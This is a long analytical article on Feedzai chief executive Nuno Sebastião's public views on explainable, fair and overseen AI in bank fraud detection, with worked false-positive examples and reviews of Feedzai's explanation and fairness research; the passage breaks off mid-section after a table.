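# Nuno Sebastião's public views on responsible AI in banking

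## Nuno Sebastião, Feedzai and what a fraud model decides

Nuno Sebastião, a Portuguese engineer and entrepreneur, is co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Feedzai, whose software scores payments and account applications for fraud on behalf of banks. Since the mid-2010s he has spoken publicly about how banks should use artificial intelligence: whether they can explain its decisions, whether it treats some customers worse than others, how it affects customers' trust and how far people should oversee it. He studied computer science at the University of Coimbra. According to CompassList's founder profile, *Nuno Sebastião*, he then worked as a consultant and ran an aerospace software start-up before joining the European Space Agency in Germany. There, from 2006 to 2010, he led the development of its satellite simulation infrastructure. He took an MBA at London Business School during those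 years and left the agency to look for funding, according to the school's *LBS Alumnus founded Feedzai raises $200M at over $1B valuation*.

Sebastião founded Feedzai with Paulo Marques and Pedro Bizarro in 2011, according to *Nuno Sebastião*, his official biography from Feedzai (the business school gives 2010). Keith Willey, who supervised Sebastião's student project at the school, recalled "a software platform looking for a market". The founders tried utilities, telecoms and health for about two years before settling on fraud detection, according to *Feedzai*, a profile on the website of EDP, the Portuguese energy company that invested early.

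Feedzai had close to 800 employees in July 2026, according to the official biography. Figures for the company's reach come mainly from Feedzai itself, and they do not agree. In mid-November 2026, its home page, *Agentic AI built to keep the world’s money moving safely*, listed yearly totals of 140 billion events and $19 trillion in payments, covering 1 billion consumers. Three weeks earlier, *About Us* listed 120 billion events and $9 trillion, and in August *A World of Safer Money* listed 90 billion events and the same $9 trillion. The value of payments can hardly have doubled in three weeks, so either one page was out of date or the pages count different things. Investors valued the company at $2 billion in October 2025, when Feedzai (2025) announced a funding round of about $75 million.

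Public payment systems have also begun to buy Feedzai's risk scores. Liang (2026) reported in *Feedzai to help secure Canada's real-time payments launch* that Canada's new instant-payment system will use them. The European Central Bank ranked Feedzai first, ahead of Capgemini, to supply fraud and risk management for the planned digital euro (ECB, 2025). The framework agreement has an estimated value of €79.1 million and a ceiling of €237.3 million, but it left the decision on actual development for later.

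### From a payment to a decision

*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), a paper by five Feedzai researchers including Bizarro, describes how a fraud detection system processes a card payment in an online shop. The system receives raw data, including the amount and the customer's email address, and computes further quantities from them, such as how many times someone has used the card in the past hour. A model trained on past payments turns all this into a fraud score. In the paper the score is a number between 0 and 1, typically the probability that a payment with these features is fraudulent.

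A second layer, made up of rules written by people, then acts on the score. Each rule has a condition and an action. For example, a rule might accept a payment if the score is below 0.5, or send it to an analyst if the amount is above a risky level. Several rules can fire at once with contradictory actions, so the system follows the one with the highest priority. Some rules check a blacklist and block any payment from an email address or card that an analyst or another rule has added to it.

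In the simplest version, the bank approves payments that score below the lower of two thresholds, blocks those above the upper one and refers the rest to an analyst. Financial institutions rarely rely on a single cut-off, according to *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026). *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a large online merchant that sent transactions with scores from 500 to 617 (scales differ between systems) to its fraud analysts. An analyst could let the transaction proceed, reject it or escalate it to a more senior colleague.

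The score is therefore only one input to the decision. A blacklist rule can block a payment to which the model gave a low score. Feedzai's whitebox explanations, the plain-language reasons it shows beside a score, would not tell the customer why that payment failed, because they explain only the score. A full answer would also need to include the rule. American Banker's *Europe's central bank taps Feedzai for digital euro fraud shield* reports that under the digital euro plan, Feedzai returns a score for every payment, and the bank or other payment provider must weigh it alongside its own controls before approving or declining. The supplier is thus responsible for producing the score carefully, while the bank is responsible for setting a sensible threshold.

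The analyst's verdict also serves as a label, a record of whether the payment was fraudulent or legitimate, from which the model can learn. Other labels arrive later, from chargebacks, the refunds that cardholders claim from their bank when they find a payment they did not make. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) therefore combines two classifiers, one of which trains on investigators' answers to recent alerts so that it can keep up as fraudsters change their methods. But when the bank blocks an honest customer's payment outright, no chargeback follows and an analyst may never review it, so the data may never show the mistake unless the customer complains.

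### When the decision is about an account

Banks also score people who apply to open an account. Fraudsters apply with a stolen or invented identity, then run up the account's credit line or use the account to receive illicit payments. *Turning the Tables* (2022) introduces a family of public datasets modelled on account applications to a large consumer bank. The datasets leave out the middle option, so the bank rejects every flagged applicant and gives the rest an account and a credit card.

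A wrong flag does more harm when someone is applying for a bank account. A shopper whose card fails can usually try another one, but an honest applicant may be left without a bank account or access to credit, as *FiFAR* (2023) points out. Holding a bank account is a basic right in the European Union.

It is also harder for the bank to find out that it was wrong. *FairGBM* (2022) uses data from a large European bank, in which each application gets its label after a few months of account activity, once it is apparent whether the owner is honest. This method gives no labels for accounts the bank never opened, so the bank sees the losses from its wrong acceptances but has hardly any evidence of its wrong refusals.

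Banks limit those refusals, usually by requiring a false positive rate (the share of legitimate applications wrongly flagged) of no more than 5%, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022). About 1% of the real applications in that study were fraudulent. At those rates, a model that receives 100,000 applications would refuse about 4,950 of the 99,000 legitimate ones, or about five for every fraudster even if it caught all 1,000. Banks set the limit mostly for commercial reasons, since each false positive may drive away a customer, as *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) explains. A bank that sets its limit to avoid losing customers has no particular reason to consider how a refusal harms someone whom no other bank will accept either.

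### One million payments

Banks handle more payments than applications, and a smaller share of them are fraudulent, so the arithmetic is different. In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraud and flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
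| Let through | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The bank stops 800 frauds and flags 4,995 honest payments, so roughly six in every seven flags are false alarms. This happens because the 0.5% false alarm rate applies to 999,000 honest payments, whereas the 80% detection rate applies to only 1,000 fraudulent ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The model is correct on 99.48% of payments, while a model that approved everything would be correct on 99.9%. The bank can cut the false alarms by raising its threshold, but more fraud will then get through.

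Six legitimate payments flagged for each fraud is, if anything, an optimistic assumption. In Feedzai's *What Best-in-Class Fraud Prevention Looks Like* (2026), a benchmark built on data from institutions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the best banks flag 12 to 14 legitimate payments for every confirmed fraud, and weaker ones sometimes flag more than 30. Confusingly, Feedzai (2026) also called this ratio the "false positive rate" when it launched the benchmark.

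The ratio and the share can move in opposite directions. Feedzai compares banks at the point where they intervene on 0.1% of payments, or 1,000 in a million. At a ratio of 13 to 1, about 929 of those flags fall on honest customers and 71 on fraudsters. The share of honest payments flagged is then under 0.1%, well below the invented model's 0.5%. But the ratio is twice as bad, because the fraud left to find is much rarer. Readers of a claim about false positives from Feedzai or its chief executive need to know which of the two it refers to. They also need to know the baseline, since the "73% fewer false positives" on the company's home page comes from one large bank and is measured against whatever system that bank had before.

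Most of Sebastião's arguments about responsible AI concern people like the customers behind those 4,995 payments. An analyst who opens a flagged case has to pick out one fraud from among six honest customers, and a score of 0.7 alone doesn't show where to look, so there is a practical case for showing reasons even before any law requires them. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the 4,995 flags are spread evenly across the bank's customers or fall mostly on older ones.

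Feedzai estimates that false positives cost banks nearly three times as much as the fraud itself, through lost sales, departing customers and complaints. Feedzai has a commercial interest in this estimate because it sells a remedy, but it is plausible that false positives cost more than fraud, and this explains why a fraud vendor would talk about trust.

The number of flagged payments affects human oversight most directly. At an invented five minutes per case, the 5,795 flagged payments would take about 483 hours to review. Too many alerts cause alert fatigue, which *FAA Framework* (2025) lists among the main difficulties of fraud investigation, and a tired reviewer who agrees with every score provides little oversight. A bank can assign more people to the work, let the software block more payments without human review, or automate part of the investigation, for which Feedzai now sells an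 AI agent. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* proposes a stricter test, under which a bank may automate only those actions for which it has enough recent, audited evidence. Human reviewers handle the rest, and the test also accounts for the limit on how many cases they can review.

### The record of his views

Sebastião has given his opinions on all this in a dozen years of interviews, an article in a trade guide, conference appearances, a few posts under his name and quotations in press releases. An early example, PYMNTS's *For Feedzai’s Sebastiao, Space Work Turns To Fraud Detection*, summarizes a podcast interview from soon after Feedzai launched its product in the United States. In it, he talked about combining data from many channels, keeping it private and tracing a fraudster's trail. He has also spoken regularly at conferences, and has speaker profiles at Paris Fintech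 Forum (*Nuno Sebastiao*) and HumanX (*Nuno Sebastião*). In July 2026, his Feedzai author page, *Nuno Sebastiao*, listed only three signed posts: one on the digital euro, one on trust in AI and one introducing a Feedzai platform.

Some of this material repeats the same statement, so it contains less independent evidence than it first appears to. In October 2025 he said that the digital euro's success would depend on AI adapting as quickly as fraud does. This prepared statement appears in Feedzai's press release, in his signed post *From a Family Photo to the Digital Euro Protector* (Sebastião, 2025), and in part in American Banker's report. The post ends with a notice that the ideas are human but that "we may leverage AI to enhance phrasing or efficiency". His posts are good evidence of positions he is willing to put his name to, but weaker evidence of how he would word them himself.

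Several of the outlets have a stake in Feedzai. EDP and the venture firm Oak HC/FT are both investors. Oak HC/FT has also published interviews with Sebastião, who has been a senior adviser to the firm since 2018. Willey, who praises Sebastião on the business school's site, says he was offered a seat on Feedzai's board. The Paypers lists Capital One as both a main investor in Feedzai and a customer. It also reports that Feedzai charges per transaction or account, so the company earns more as banks run more of their business through its models.

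Sebastião recommends what he sells. He may still be right, and he has seen these systems at work in more banks than most of their critics have. But when an investor's website repeats one of his claims, it brings the claim to more people without adding evidence. Support for the claim has to come from research, regulators or a bank's own measured results.

Feedzai's statements do not necessarily reflect Sebastião's own views. When Feedzai (2026) opened its network-based fraud score to banks of all sizes in June, it quoted Pedro Barata, the chief product officer. Dan Holmes, a vice president, was the spokesman for the benchmark, and many of the company's technical and ethical claims come from Bizarro.

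## Up to 2018: explaining decisions to analysts and auditors

Sebastião first argued for explainable AI on behalf of the employee who has to look at a flagged payment, in a handful of interviews in 2016 and 2017 and in one signed article. Two of the interviews, which Patricia Kemp, a partner at Oak HC/FT, conducted for the firm's website, are misleadingly dated 18 January 2022 there. In one, *In Conversation with Nuno Sebastião, CEO of Feedzai* (Kemp, 2022), she asks about the dispute between Apple and the FBI over access to an iPhone, which was in the news in early 2016, and Sebastião mentions that Feedzai recently passed $1 billion in payments a day. The Paypers' *Nuno Sebastiao, Feedzai* (2016), an interview of 21 March 2016, dates a press report of the same milestone to February. In the other, *Deep Dive into AI & FinTech with Nuno Sebastiao, CEO, Feedzai* (Kemp, 2022), he looks forward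 to AI Deep Dive, a Money20/20 conference event with Steve Wozniak among the speakers. Feedzai's *Steve Wozniak, Dr. Michio Kaku, and More to Speak* (2017) announced that event for 22 October 2017, so the interview must date from shortly before.

Kemp, the interviewer, also had a connection to Feedzai. When Oak HC/FT invested in May 2015, FT Partners (2015), which advised Feedzai on the deal, announced that she would join Feedzai's board.

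### A score with its reasons

Sebastião gave the fullest early account of his position on "Payments on Fire", a podcast by the consultancy Glenbrook. The transcript, *Machine Learning in Fraud Management* (Peabody, 2016), is dated 7 July 2016. He told the host, George Peabody, that machine learning had historically been a "black box" that produced a score the user had to trust. Peabody said this was not much help to an analyst with the case in a queue. Sebastião agreed and added that auditors needed reasons too. Feedzai's system gave an explanation with its score "because you still need people to look at this".

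The system he described used random forests, models that combine the results of many decision trees. Feedzai had written its own version, partly for speed and partly to extract the reasons behind each result. A "semantic layer" then turned the model's logic into sentences an analyst could read. Several models ran on each payment, some trained on a year of data and others on as little as five minutes, and each produced a score with its own explanation. A final stage combined them into one recommendation. This recommendation is harder to explain, because the analyst needs to know why the models together led to it, and a list of each model's reasons doesn't show that.

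His main example was about selling more. A merchant that receives an order from a country it has never sold to would normally block it, because it knows nothing about customers there. With a favourable score and the reasons for it, the merchant lets the order through. He made the same case for banks. He said one large American institution had been turning away about half of its online applicants, and with Feedzai it could accept around 90% at the same level of risk. Its staff then had more work following up with the new customers and deciding which products to offer them. These are his own figures for a bank he did not name. In March he had told The Paypers that an American retail bank had raised approvals by 70%. Going from 50% to 90% would be a rise of 80%, so he was either describing two banks or rounding loosely.

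He was also selling automation. He told Kemp in 2016 that protecting commerce used to depend on people reviewing orders manually, and that Feedzai was "automating this critical process". In the March interview he hoped to free commerce from "manual human verification processes", and a few answers later he said that "there is still going to be a person that gives the go-ahead". These statements are compatible if the software decides the easy cases and people decide the hard ones, but he didn't describe that division.

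In its blog summary of the podcast, Feedzai wrote that "humans take the final call". That sentence is not in the transcript, and it gives humans a larger role than Sebastião did, because deciding a case goes beyond looking at it.

By the autumn of 2017, Feedzai was using the name Machine Teaching for the next stage of machine learning, in which the system would show its operators what it had found. Sebastião told Kemp that current machine learning was "only an intermediary step" towards it. The company's main models managed risk, while "secondary models" explained what those models were doing. When Kemp asked whether AI could completely replace any area of banking, Sebastião said that Feedzai thought of it as a tool to augment people.

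A well-known weakness of using one model to explain another is that the second only approximates the first, so it can offer a sensible reason that had little to do with the score. Bizarro called whitebox explanations only a first step, according to Future of Business and Tech's *In Pursuit of AI That Tells Us Why*. Two years later, in a trade guide from The Paypers, he was still writing of "a machine that teaches". He described there a ranking of the model's most important inputs and a few plain sentences about each score, which is close to what Sebastião had described in 2016.

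### The 2017 article and the code of ethics

In a signed article in the 2017/2018 edition of The Paypers' fraud prevention guide, Sebastião advised banks to look for three things in a machine learning system: a complete view of each customer, a fast reaction to new fraud, and explainability. He recommended explainability because an organisation can audit a system whose reasoning it can interpret, and so leave "trails of explanations for compliance", and because better explanations let banks and merchants "deliver greater customer experience".

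Both the regulatory and the commercial arguments were in place by 2017, but the commercial one is less developed. He doesn't say how an explanation reaches the customer, and the whitebox processing he describes communicates its reasons "to the human analyst". The most likely link between explanations and customers is the one from the podcast, where a better-informed reviewer blocks fewer honest people, but a customer whom the bank refuses still doesn't learn why. That customer is more prominent in the Future of Business and Tech piece, which promotes a Feedzai e-book on ethics and opens with a home buyer whose bank can't tell them why it turned down their loan.

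Sebastião gives bias one sentence in the article and credits the work on it to Bizarro, who had drawn up an internal AI Code of Ethics to reduce bias and protect data. Feedzai's data scientists took it as an oath, called the "AI-ppocratic Oath" within the company. Bizarro explained the thinking at Money20/20, as Cocheo reported in *Is AI ethical?* He said models should assess people by their behaviour and exclude characteristics such as age or gender. He also wanted accountability for harm, as doctors face for malpractice, and said engineers often know the flaws in their systems but keep quiet "because they don't think anybody cares". An oath can encourage them to speak up, but it gives a refused customer no way to challenge the result. Bizarro's rule about behaviour also protects less against bias than it seems to, because behaviour can differ systematically with age or income.

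Sebastião presented the code to a much larger audience on 6 November 2017, when he introduced Stephen Hawking at the opening night of Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Feedzai had invited Hawking, who spoke by video link. According to Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017), Sebastião said that he and his team wanted to promote AI that is "ethical and controllable". Feedzai was pushing for a code of ethics that would commit everyone to building AI that is fair and "verifiable", helps society and harms no one. Evolving Science reported that Sebastião called AI an "incredible tool" at an early stage and said people needed to make sure it was put to good use.

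Hawking warned that AI might develop a will of its own and could be "the best or worst thing" to happen to humanity, according to The Irish Times' *AI might be best and worst thing to happen to humanity*. These concerns were far removed from card fraud, but sharing a stage with him associated Feedzai with them. For a fraud model, the terms have narrower meanings. "Controllable" means that someone can stop a wrong decision, and "verifiable" means that someone can check the reason for it.

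### Who takes the final call?

Sebastião told Peabody that some of Feedzai's contracts in 2016 required a decision within 100 milliseconds, with thousands of payments arriving at the same time. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment by Feedzai's own researchers in which professional analysts who could see the fraud score took about 45 seconds per payment, roughly 450 times that limit. People therefore can't make the final decision on a payment that has to clear immediately. They can only review the payments that the system holds back, set the rules beforehand, or correct mistakes afterwards.

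Analysts review a minority of cases. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* describes an online merchant whose system automatically approved 82.1% of transactions and rejected 3.2%. The remaining 15% or so went to analysts, along with some others that the merchant's own rules sent them. Those cases had Sebastião's "person that gives the go-ahead". For most of the automatic rejections, no one read the reasons, however clear, before the system refused the transaction.

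Instant payments leave much less time for review than online orders, which a shop can hold for a minute before sending the goods. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant payments, counts an alert as expired if its time window passes before an analyst resolves it. It assumes that the median review takes six minutes and that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review, but only 55% of the scams in which a fraudster has tricked the victim into paying. No public data was available for the review times, and the accuracy figures were not calibrated, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. FF News' *Feedzai Research Publishes OpenL2D* describes a Feedzai tool for testing ways to choose which cases analysts should review, with a dataset of 50 simulated analysts. The results varied widely with the analysts' capacity and with how much they differed from one another.

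People who set thresholds have power over every payment, including those that clear in milliseconds. Sebastião recognised this in the podcast, saying that the human part comes in when people determine what they are looking for, and that each institution has its own appetite for risk. But a manager who sets a threshold decides how many honest customers the bank will block, without seeing any of them.

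A bank can correct a mistaken acceptance more easily than a mistaken refusal. The American bank in his example could accept applicants, limit what they could do and then look more closely, but it gets no second look at the people it refuses. In his early account, humans therefore do oversee referred cases and policy, but their oversight is weakest for the people the software turns away.

### Do explanations help analysts?

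Sebastião told The Paypers that a person with a whitebox explanation "has much greater confidence on making the right decision". Jesus and colleagues at Feedzai later tested whether the decisions were better. They gave three professional fraud analysts real transactions from an online retailer, all from the uncertain band that analysts normally review. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well.

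Each explanation listed, in readable language, the six inputs that contributed most to the score, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. Three common methods produced the lists. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to their scores, SHAP divides the score among the inputs, and TreeInterpreter traces the contributions through the decision trees.

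Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai that included Bizarro, then repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, whereas half the transactions in the first study's samples were fraudulent. They also let analysts escalate a case, as they do at work. The team added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing randomly chosen inputs and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

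| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
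| With random inputs | – | – | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 experiment, analysts with explanations were faster but less accurate than analysts with data alone, though only the difference in speed was statistically significant. Accuracy fell significantly when analysts had the score without explanations, to 51%, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced sample. Analysts with explanations recovered part of that loss, but the recovery could have been chance. The gain in speed also came from the score, since adding an explanation to it made no significant difference to the time. Analysts with explanations wrongly rejected 10% to 13% of legitimate transactions, compared with 16% for those with data alone and 20% for those with the score but no explanations. This result points in Sebastião's favour, but these differences were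 not significant either.

Accuracy means little in the second experiment, where an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through wrong decisions:

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of honest orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds let through) ÷ (4 × value of all honest orders)

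The weights come from the merchant's data and from the analysts. Blocking an honest $100 order costs the merchant $80 rather than the full $100, because the customer may pay another way or come back later. Missing a $100 fraud costs $300. The weight of 4 counts each honest order once for the sale and three more times for the customer's future business. The calculation leaves out the trouble caused to the blocked customer.

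On this measure the explanations made no significant difference. They slowed the analysts down, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter (the times include ten minutes for every escalated case). The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones. Yet the analysts felt better informed. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, the method with the highest revenue loss. Sebastião was right that explanations raise confidence, but in this experiment the extra confidence did not come with better decisions.

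Results from three analysts at one merchant can't settle the matter for every bank. The analysts saw the explanations for only a short time and received no feedback on their mistakes, and they met the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the times. Some also checked the explanations more carefully than they might have at work. Bizarro uses the first result to argue for testing product features on real users in *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework*, a set of slides on Feedzai's later guide to responsible AI. But the slides leave out the second experiment, which is more damaging to the case for explanations.

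Newer systems write out their reasons in full sentences, much as Sebastião wanted in 2016. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one in live use against money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. A language model turns the ten largest SHAP contributions into a short narrative for the analyst. The paper reports that 89% of the system's alerts proved worthwhile, against 61% under the old rules, and that analysts found the narratives less tiring than raw SHAP charts. But the paper compares a whole new system with a set of rules, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the narratives. The analysts' approval is also the kind of evidence that proved unreliable in the 2022 experiment.

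Fluent prose may even make a wrong score more convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. They made people rely more on the AI's predictions, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. This is a serious risk for a bank if its platform learns automatically from analysts' decisions, as Sebastião recommended in his 2017 article, because the next model learns the same mistake when a persuasive explanation leads an analyst to confirm a wrong score.

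Explanations do help in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that all three types of explanation tested made people better at detecting deceptive text. The benefit depends on whether an explanation gives people usable information that they would otherwise miss. That fits the fraud results, since the merchant's analysts could already see the transaction and the model probably relied on the same signals they did. It also suggests that Sebastião's argument is strongest for the merchant with an order from an unfamiliar country, who lacks knowledge that a model trained on many merchants' payments could supply.

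None of these experiments tested his other argument, about auditors. An auditor needs the stated reason to be the true one, whether or not it helps an analyst decide. When Jesus and colleagues used different methods to explain the same model's scores on the same transactions, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available inputs, and one input appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107, and its most common input appeared in 45.3%. The reasons in a bank's audit trail therefore depend partly on the explanation method the bank chose, and an auditor would have to check that method before relying on the trail.

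## 2019 to 2024: bias, financial inclusion and AI law

Sebastião gave an interview to Gulru Atak Gundmen, an innovation lead at the American bank Citi, most likely in 2020 or the first months of 2021. Feedzai published an abridged transcript without a date, but Sebastião speaks of the pandemic as the current crisis, and an old Feedzai author page lists the post below the announcement of the March 2021 funding round of $200 million.

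Sebastião said that banks could fight fraud together without passing on their customers' details, because "we can share a behavior" instead. Feedzai learns "profiles", which are patterns of behaviour with no name attached. If a profile has been linked to fraud at one bank, Feedzai can recognise and flag it at another.

A profile can still be personal data after the name is removed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified, even indirectly, and its recitals treat singling a person out as one way of identifying them. A general pattern, such as a new account that receives many small transfers and passes them on the same night, fits thousands of people and is probably safe to share. But Sebastião also called the profile a "fingerprint", which suggests something unique to one person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025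 that data without names may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of tracing the person. That ruling is little help here, because the second bank matches the profile to its own client, whose name it knows, and is handling personal data from then on at the latest. A mistaken flag on an honest customer could also spread from bank to bank.

He also said that digital services had made it cheaper to serve people whom banks had not served because of the cost. He mentioned clients in India but gave no figures. The argument is sound, but cost is only one barrier. People opening a first account have little history for a fraud model to judge, so a bank that can now afford to serve them may still turn them away. Sebastião does not discuss that risk in the transcript.

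### Bias becomes a company theme

In a press release of 17 March 2021, Feedzai warned that AI could shut some groups out of financial services based on factors such as race, age or place of residence, and announced a remedy called Fairband (Feedzai, 2021). The release quotes Bizarro. In a post later that year, Feedzai credited him with making ethical AI the company's mission about six years earlier, after he realised that models trained on human data pick up human biases. Other posts on the subject appear under a researcher's name on Feedzai's *Pedro Saleiro* page.

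There are no known public statements by Sebastião from 2019 to 2024 about bias in AI, in English or Portuguese, though he may well have discussed it at conferences. The claims that follow are his company's, and they continue the work that Bizarro began with the AI Code of Ethics.

In 2017 Bizarro wanted models to leave out characteristics such as age, but the company's approach later changed. The new tools need applicants' ages, at least during development, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model treats older people worse.

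Suppose that 100,000 honest people under 50 and 100,000 honest people aged 50 or over apply for an account. The model wrongly flags 1% of the younger group and 3% of the older one, so the bank refuses 1,000 of the younger people and 3,000 of the older ones. The overall false positive rate is 2%, which is within the usual 5% limit and does not show the difference between the groups.

Feedzai's researchers measure the difference by dividing the lowest group false positive rate by the highest. Equal rates would give 1, and here the result is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues found in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) that ordinary methods of choosing a model for a real bank's account applications gave ratios of only 0.34 to 0.45, so honest applicants in one age group were two to three times as likely to be refused as those in the other.

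### Fairband and the 93% claim

Before training a model, data scientists choose its settings, or hyperparameters, such as the type of model and how many legitimate cases to leave out of the training data. They usually try many combinations and keep the one that catches the most fraud. In *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020), Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues noticed that models of nearly equal accuracy could differ widely in fairness. On one public dataset, a model 0.8% less accurate than the best was 44.8% fairer.

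Fairband searches for such models. In its first round it trains 81 random candidates on about 1% of the data, keeps the best 27, trains those on three times as much data, and carries on in this way until one candidate remains. Later rounds start with fewer candidates and more data. An existing method, Hyperband, does the same but ranks candidates by accuracy alone. Fairband ranks them by

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × fairness

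and adjusts the weight as it goes:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average accuracy) + 0.5

If the candidates so far average 0.4 for fairness and 0.6 for accuracy, α is 0.4, and the next selection gives fairness more weight than accuracy.

Feedzai advertised that Fairband made models fairer "by up to 93%, on average", with no extra training cost and "near-zero sacrifice" in accuracy. The claim about training cost holds up, since Cruz and colleagues gave every method the same computing budget. The 93% is the average of four relative gains over Hyperband, on four very different datasets:

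| Dataset and task | Fairness with Hyperband | Fairness with Fairband | Relative gain in fairness | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors Choose: school projects likely to miss their funding | 0.35 | 0.87 | 152% | 6.4% |
| Adult: people on low incomes who qualify for aid | 0.53 | 0.94 | 76.2% | 9.4% |
| COMPAS: people who will reoffend | 0.24 | 0.42 | 72.6% | 4.1% |
| Bank: fraudulent account applications | 0.44 | 0.75 | 70.6% | 9.3% |
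| Average | | | 92.9% | 7.3% |

Only the last dataset comes from a bank, and it shows the smallest gain. The average combines two measures of fairness. For the school projects and the aid programme, the researchers compared how often the model found those who needed help, and for the other two datasets they compared wrongful flags. The school projects, which have nothing to do with fraud, raise the average above 90%.

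The drop in accuracy is harder to reconcile with the press release. On the bank's data, recall (the share of fraud the model catches) fell from 69.0% to 62.6%, so 64 more of every 1,000 fraudulent applications would get through. Saleiro, who worked on Fairband, later said in a discussion published by Feedzai that losing a few percentage points of accuracy in fraud detection can mean "severe monetary losses".

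Percentage gains also depend on the starting point. In the 2021 paper, Cruz and colleagues reported a 111% gain in fairness on the bank's data, with recall falling from 68.4% to 64.0%. Fairband reached a fairness ratio of 0.74, almost the same as before. The gain looked larger because Hyperband chose less fair models this time, with an average ratio of 0.35. Random search, which did not consider fairness, reached 0.45 and caught nearly as much fraud as Hyperband.

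Nor does a better ratio say who benefits. A 93% gain would raise the ratio in the two-group example from 0.33 to 0.64, and the bank could get there in several ways:

| | Honest younger people refused | Honest older people refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.33 |
| Fewer older people refused | 1,000 | 1,554 | 0.64 |
| Same total, divided more evenly | 1,566 | 2,434 | 0.64 |
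| More younger people refused | 1,930 | 3,000 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the bank has helped nobody. The real results are probably closest to the row above, because the researchers set every model's threshold for an overall false positive rate of about 5%. They calculated that Fairband's models would approve 411 more honest older applicants a month than Hyperband's. Because the overall rate stays roughly constant, about as many honest younger applicants would be refused instead. That may well be fairer, but it does not reduce the number of people wrongly refused.

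### FairGBM

FairGBM, which Feedzai's researchers published in 2022, works during training. It builds on gradient boosting, a method that adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. FairGBM adds a penalty when one group's false positive rate is higher than another's. After each tree, it checks the gap and increases the penalty's weight if the gap persists, so that closing the gap counts for more when the next tree is trained.

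A false positive rate changes in jumps, as applicants cross the threshold, so the algorithm cannot use it to determine which way to adjust the scores. The researchers therefore fit the trees to a smooth approximation of the rate and use the actual rate to set the penalty's weight.

*FairGBM*'s results are much better than Fairband's. When the researchers chose among trained models mainly for fraud detection, *FairGBM* raised the fairness ratio on the bank's data from 0.36 to 0.80, while recall (the share of fraud caught) went from 67.3% to 66.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. This supports the claim in Feedzai's *Built-in Responsible AI* (2023) that FairGBM doubles fairness "without seeing a loss in detection", at least for one bank and two age groups. Recall was lower, at 64.7%, for models with an average fairness ratio of 0.90.

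Based on such results, Feedzai has told banks since 2021 that they face a "false choice" between security and fairness. Feedzai's *CRAI Keynote Responsible AI the TRUST Framework* (2025) still makes the argument with the same two measures, the ratio and recall. The company's researchers were more careful. In 2021 Cruz and colleagues wrote that they had "once again" documented "the known inverse relation between fairness and predictive performance". The evidence fits both statements if the first improvements in fairness reduce fraud detection only slightly and later ones reduce it more. A bank that has looked only at fraud losses can probably become much fairer while missing little additional fraud, but it will eventually have to decide how much more fraud to accept for the next improvement. Feedzai leaves that decision to the bank, which may also deploy the less fair model.

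### When fraud rates differ

Equal false positive rates are only one definition of fairness. Another requires that flagged applicants be equally likely to be fraudsters in every group, whether older or younger. A model generally cannot meet both definitions if fraud is more common among applications from one group, and in the bank's data the fraud rate varies with the age given on the application.

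Suppose the younger group in the example also contains 500 fraudulent applications and the older group 1,500, and the model catches 70% of them in each group.

| | Honest people flagged | Frauds flagged | Share of flags that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 1% and 3%: younger | 1,000 | 350 | 26% |
| Rates of 1% and 3%: older | 3,000 | 1,050 | 26% |
| Rates of 2% and 2%: younger | 2,000 | 350 | 15% |
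| Rates of 2% and 2%: older | 2,000 | 1,050 | 34% |

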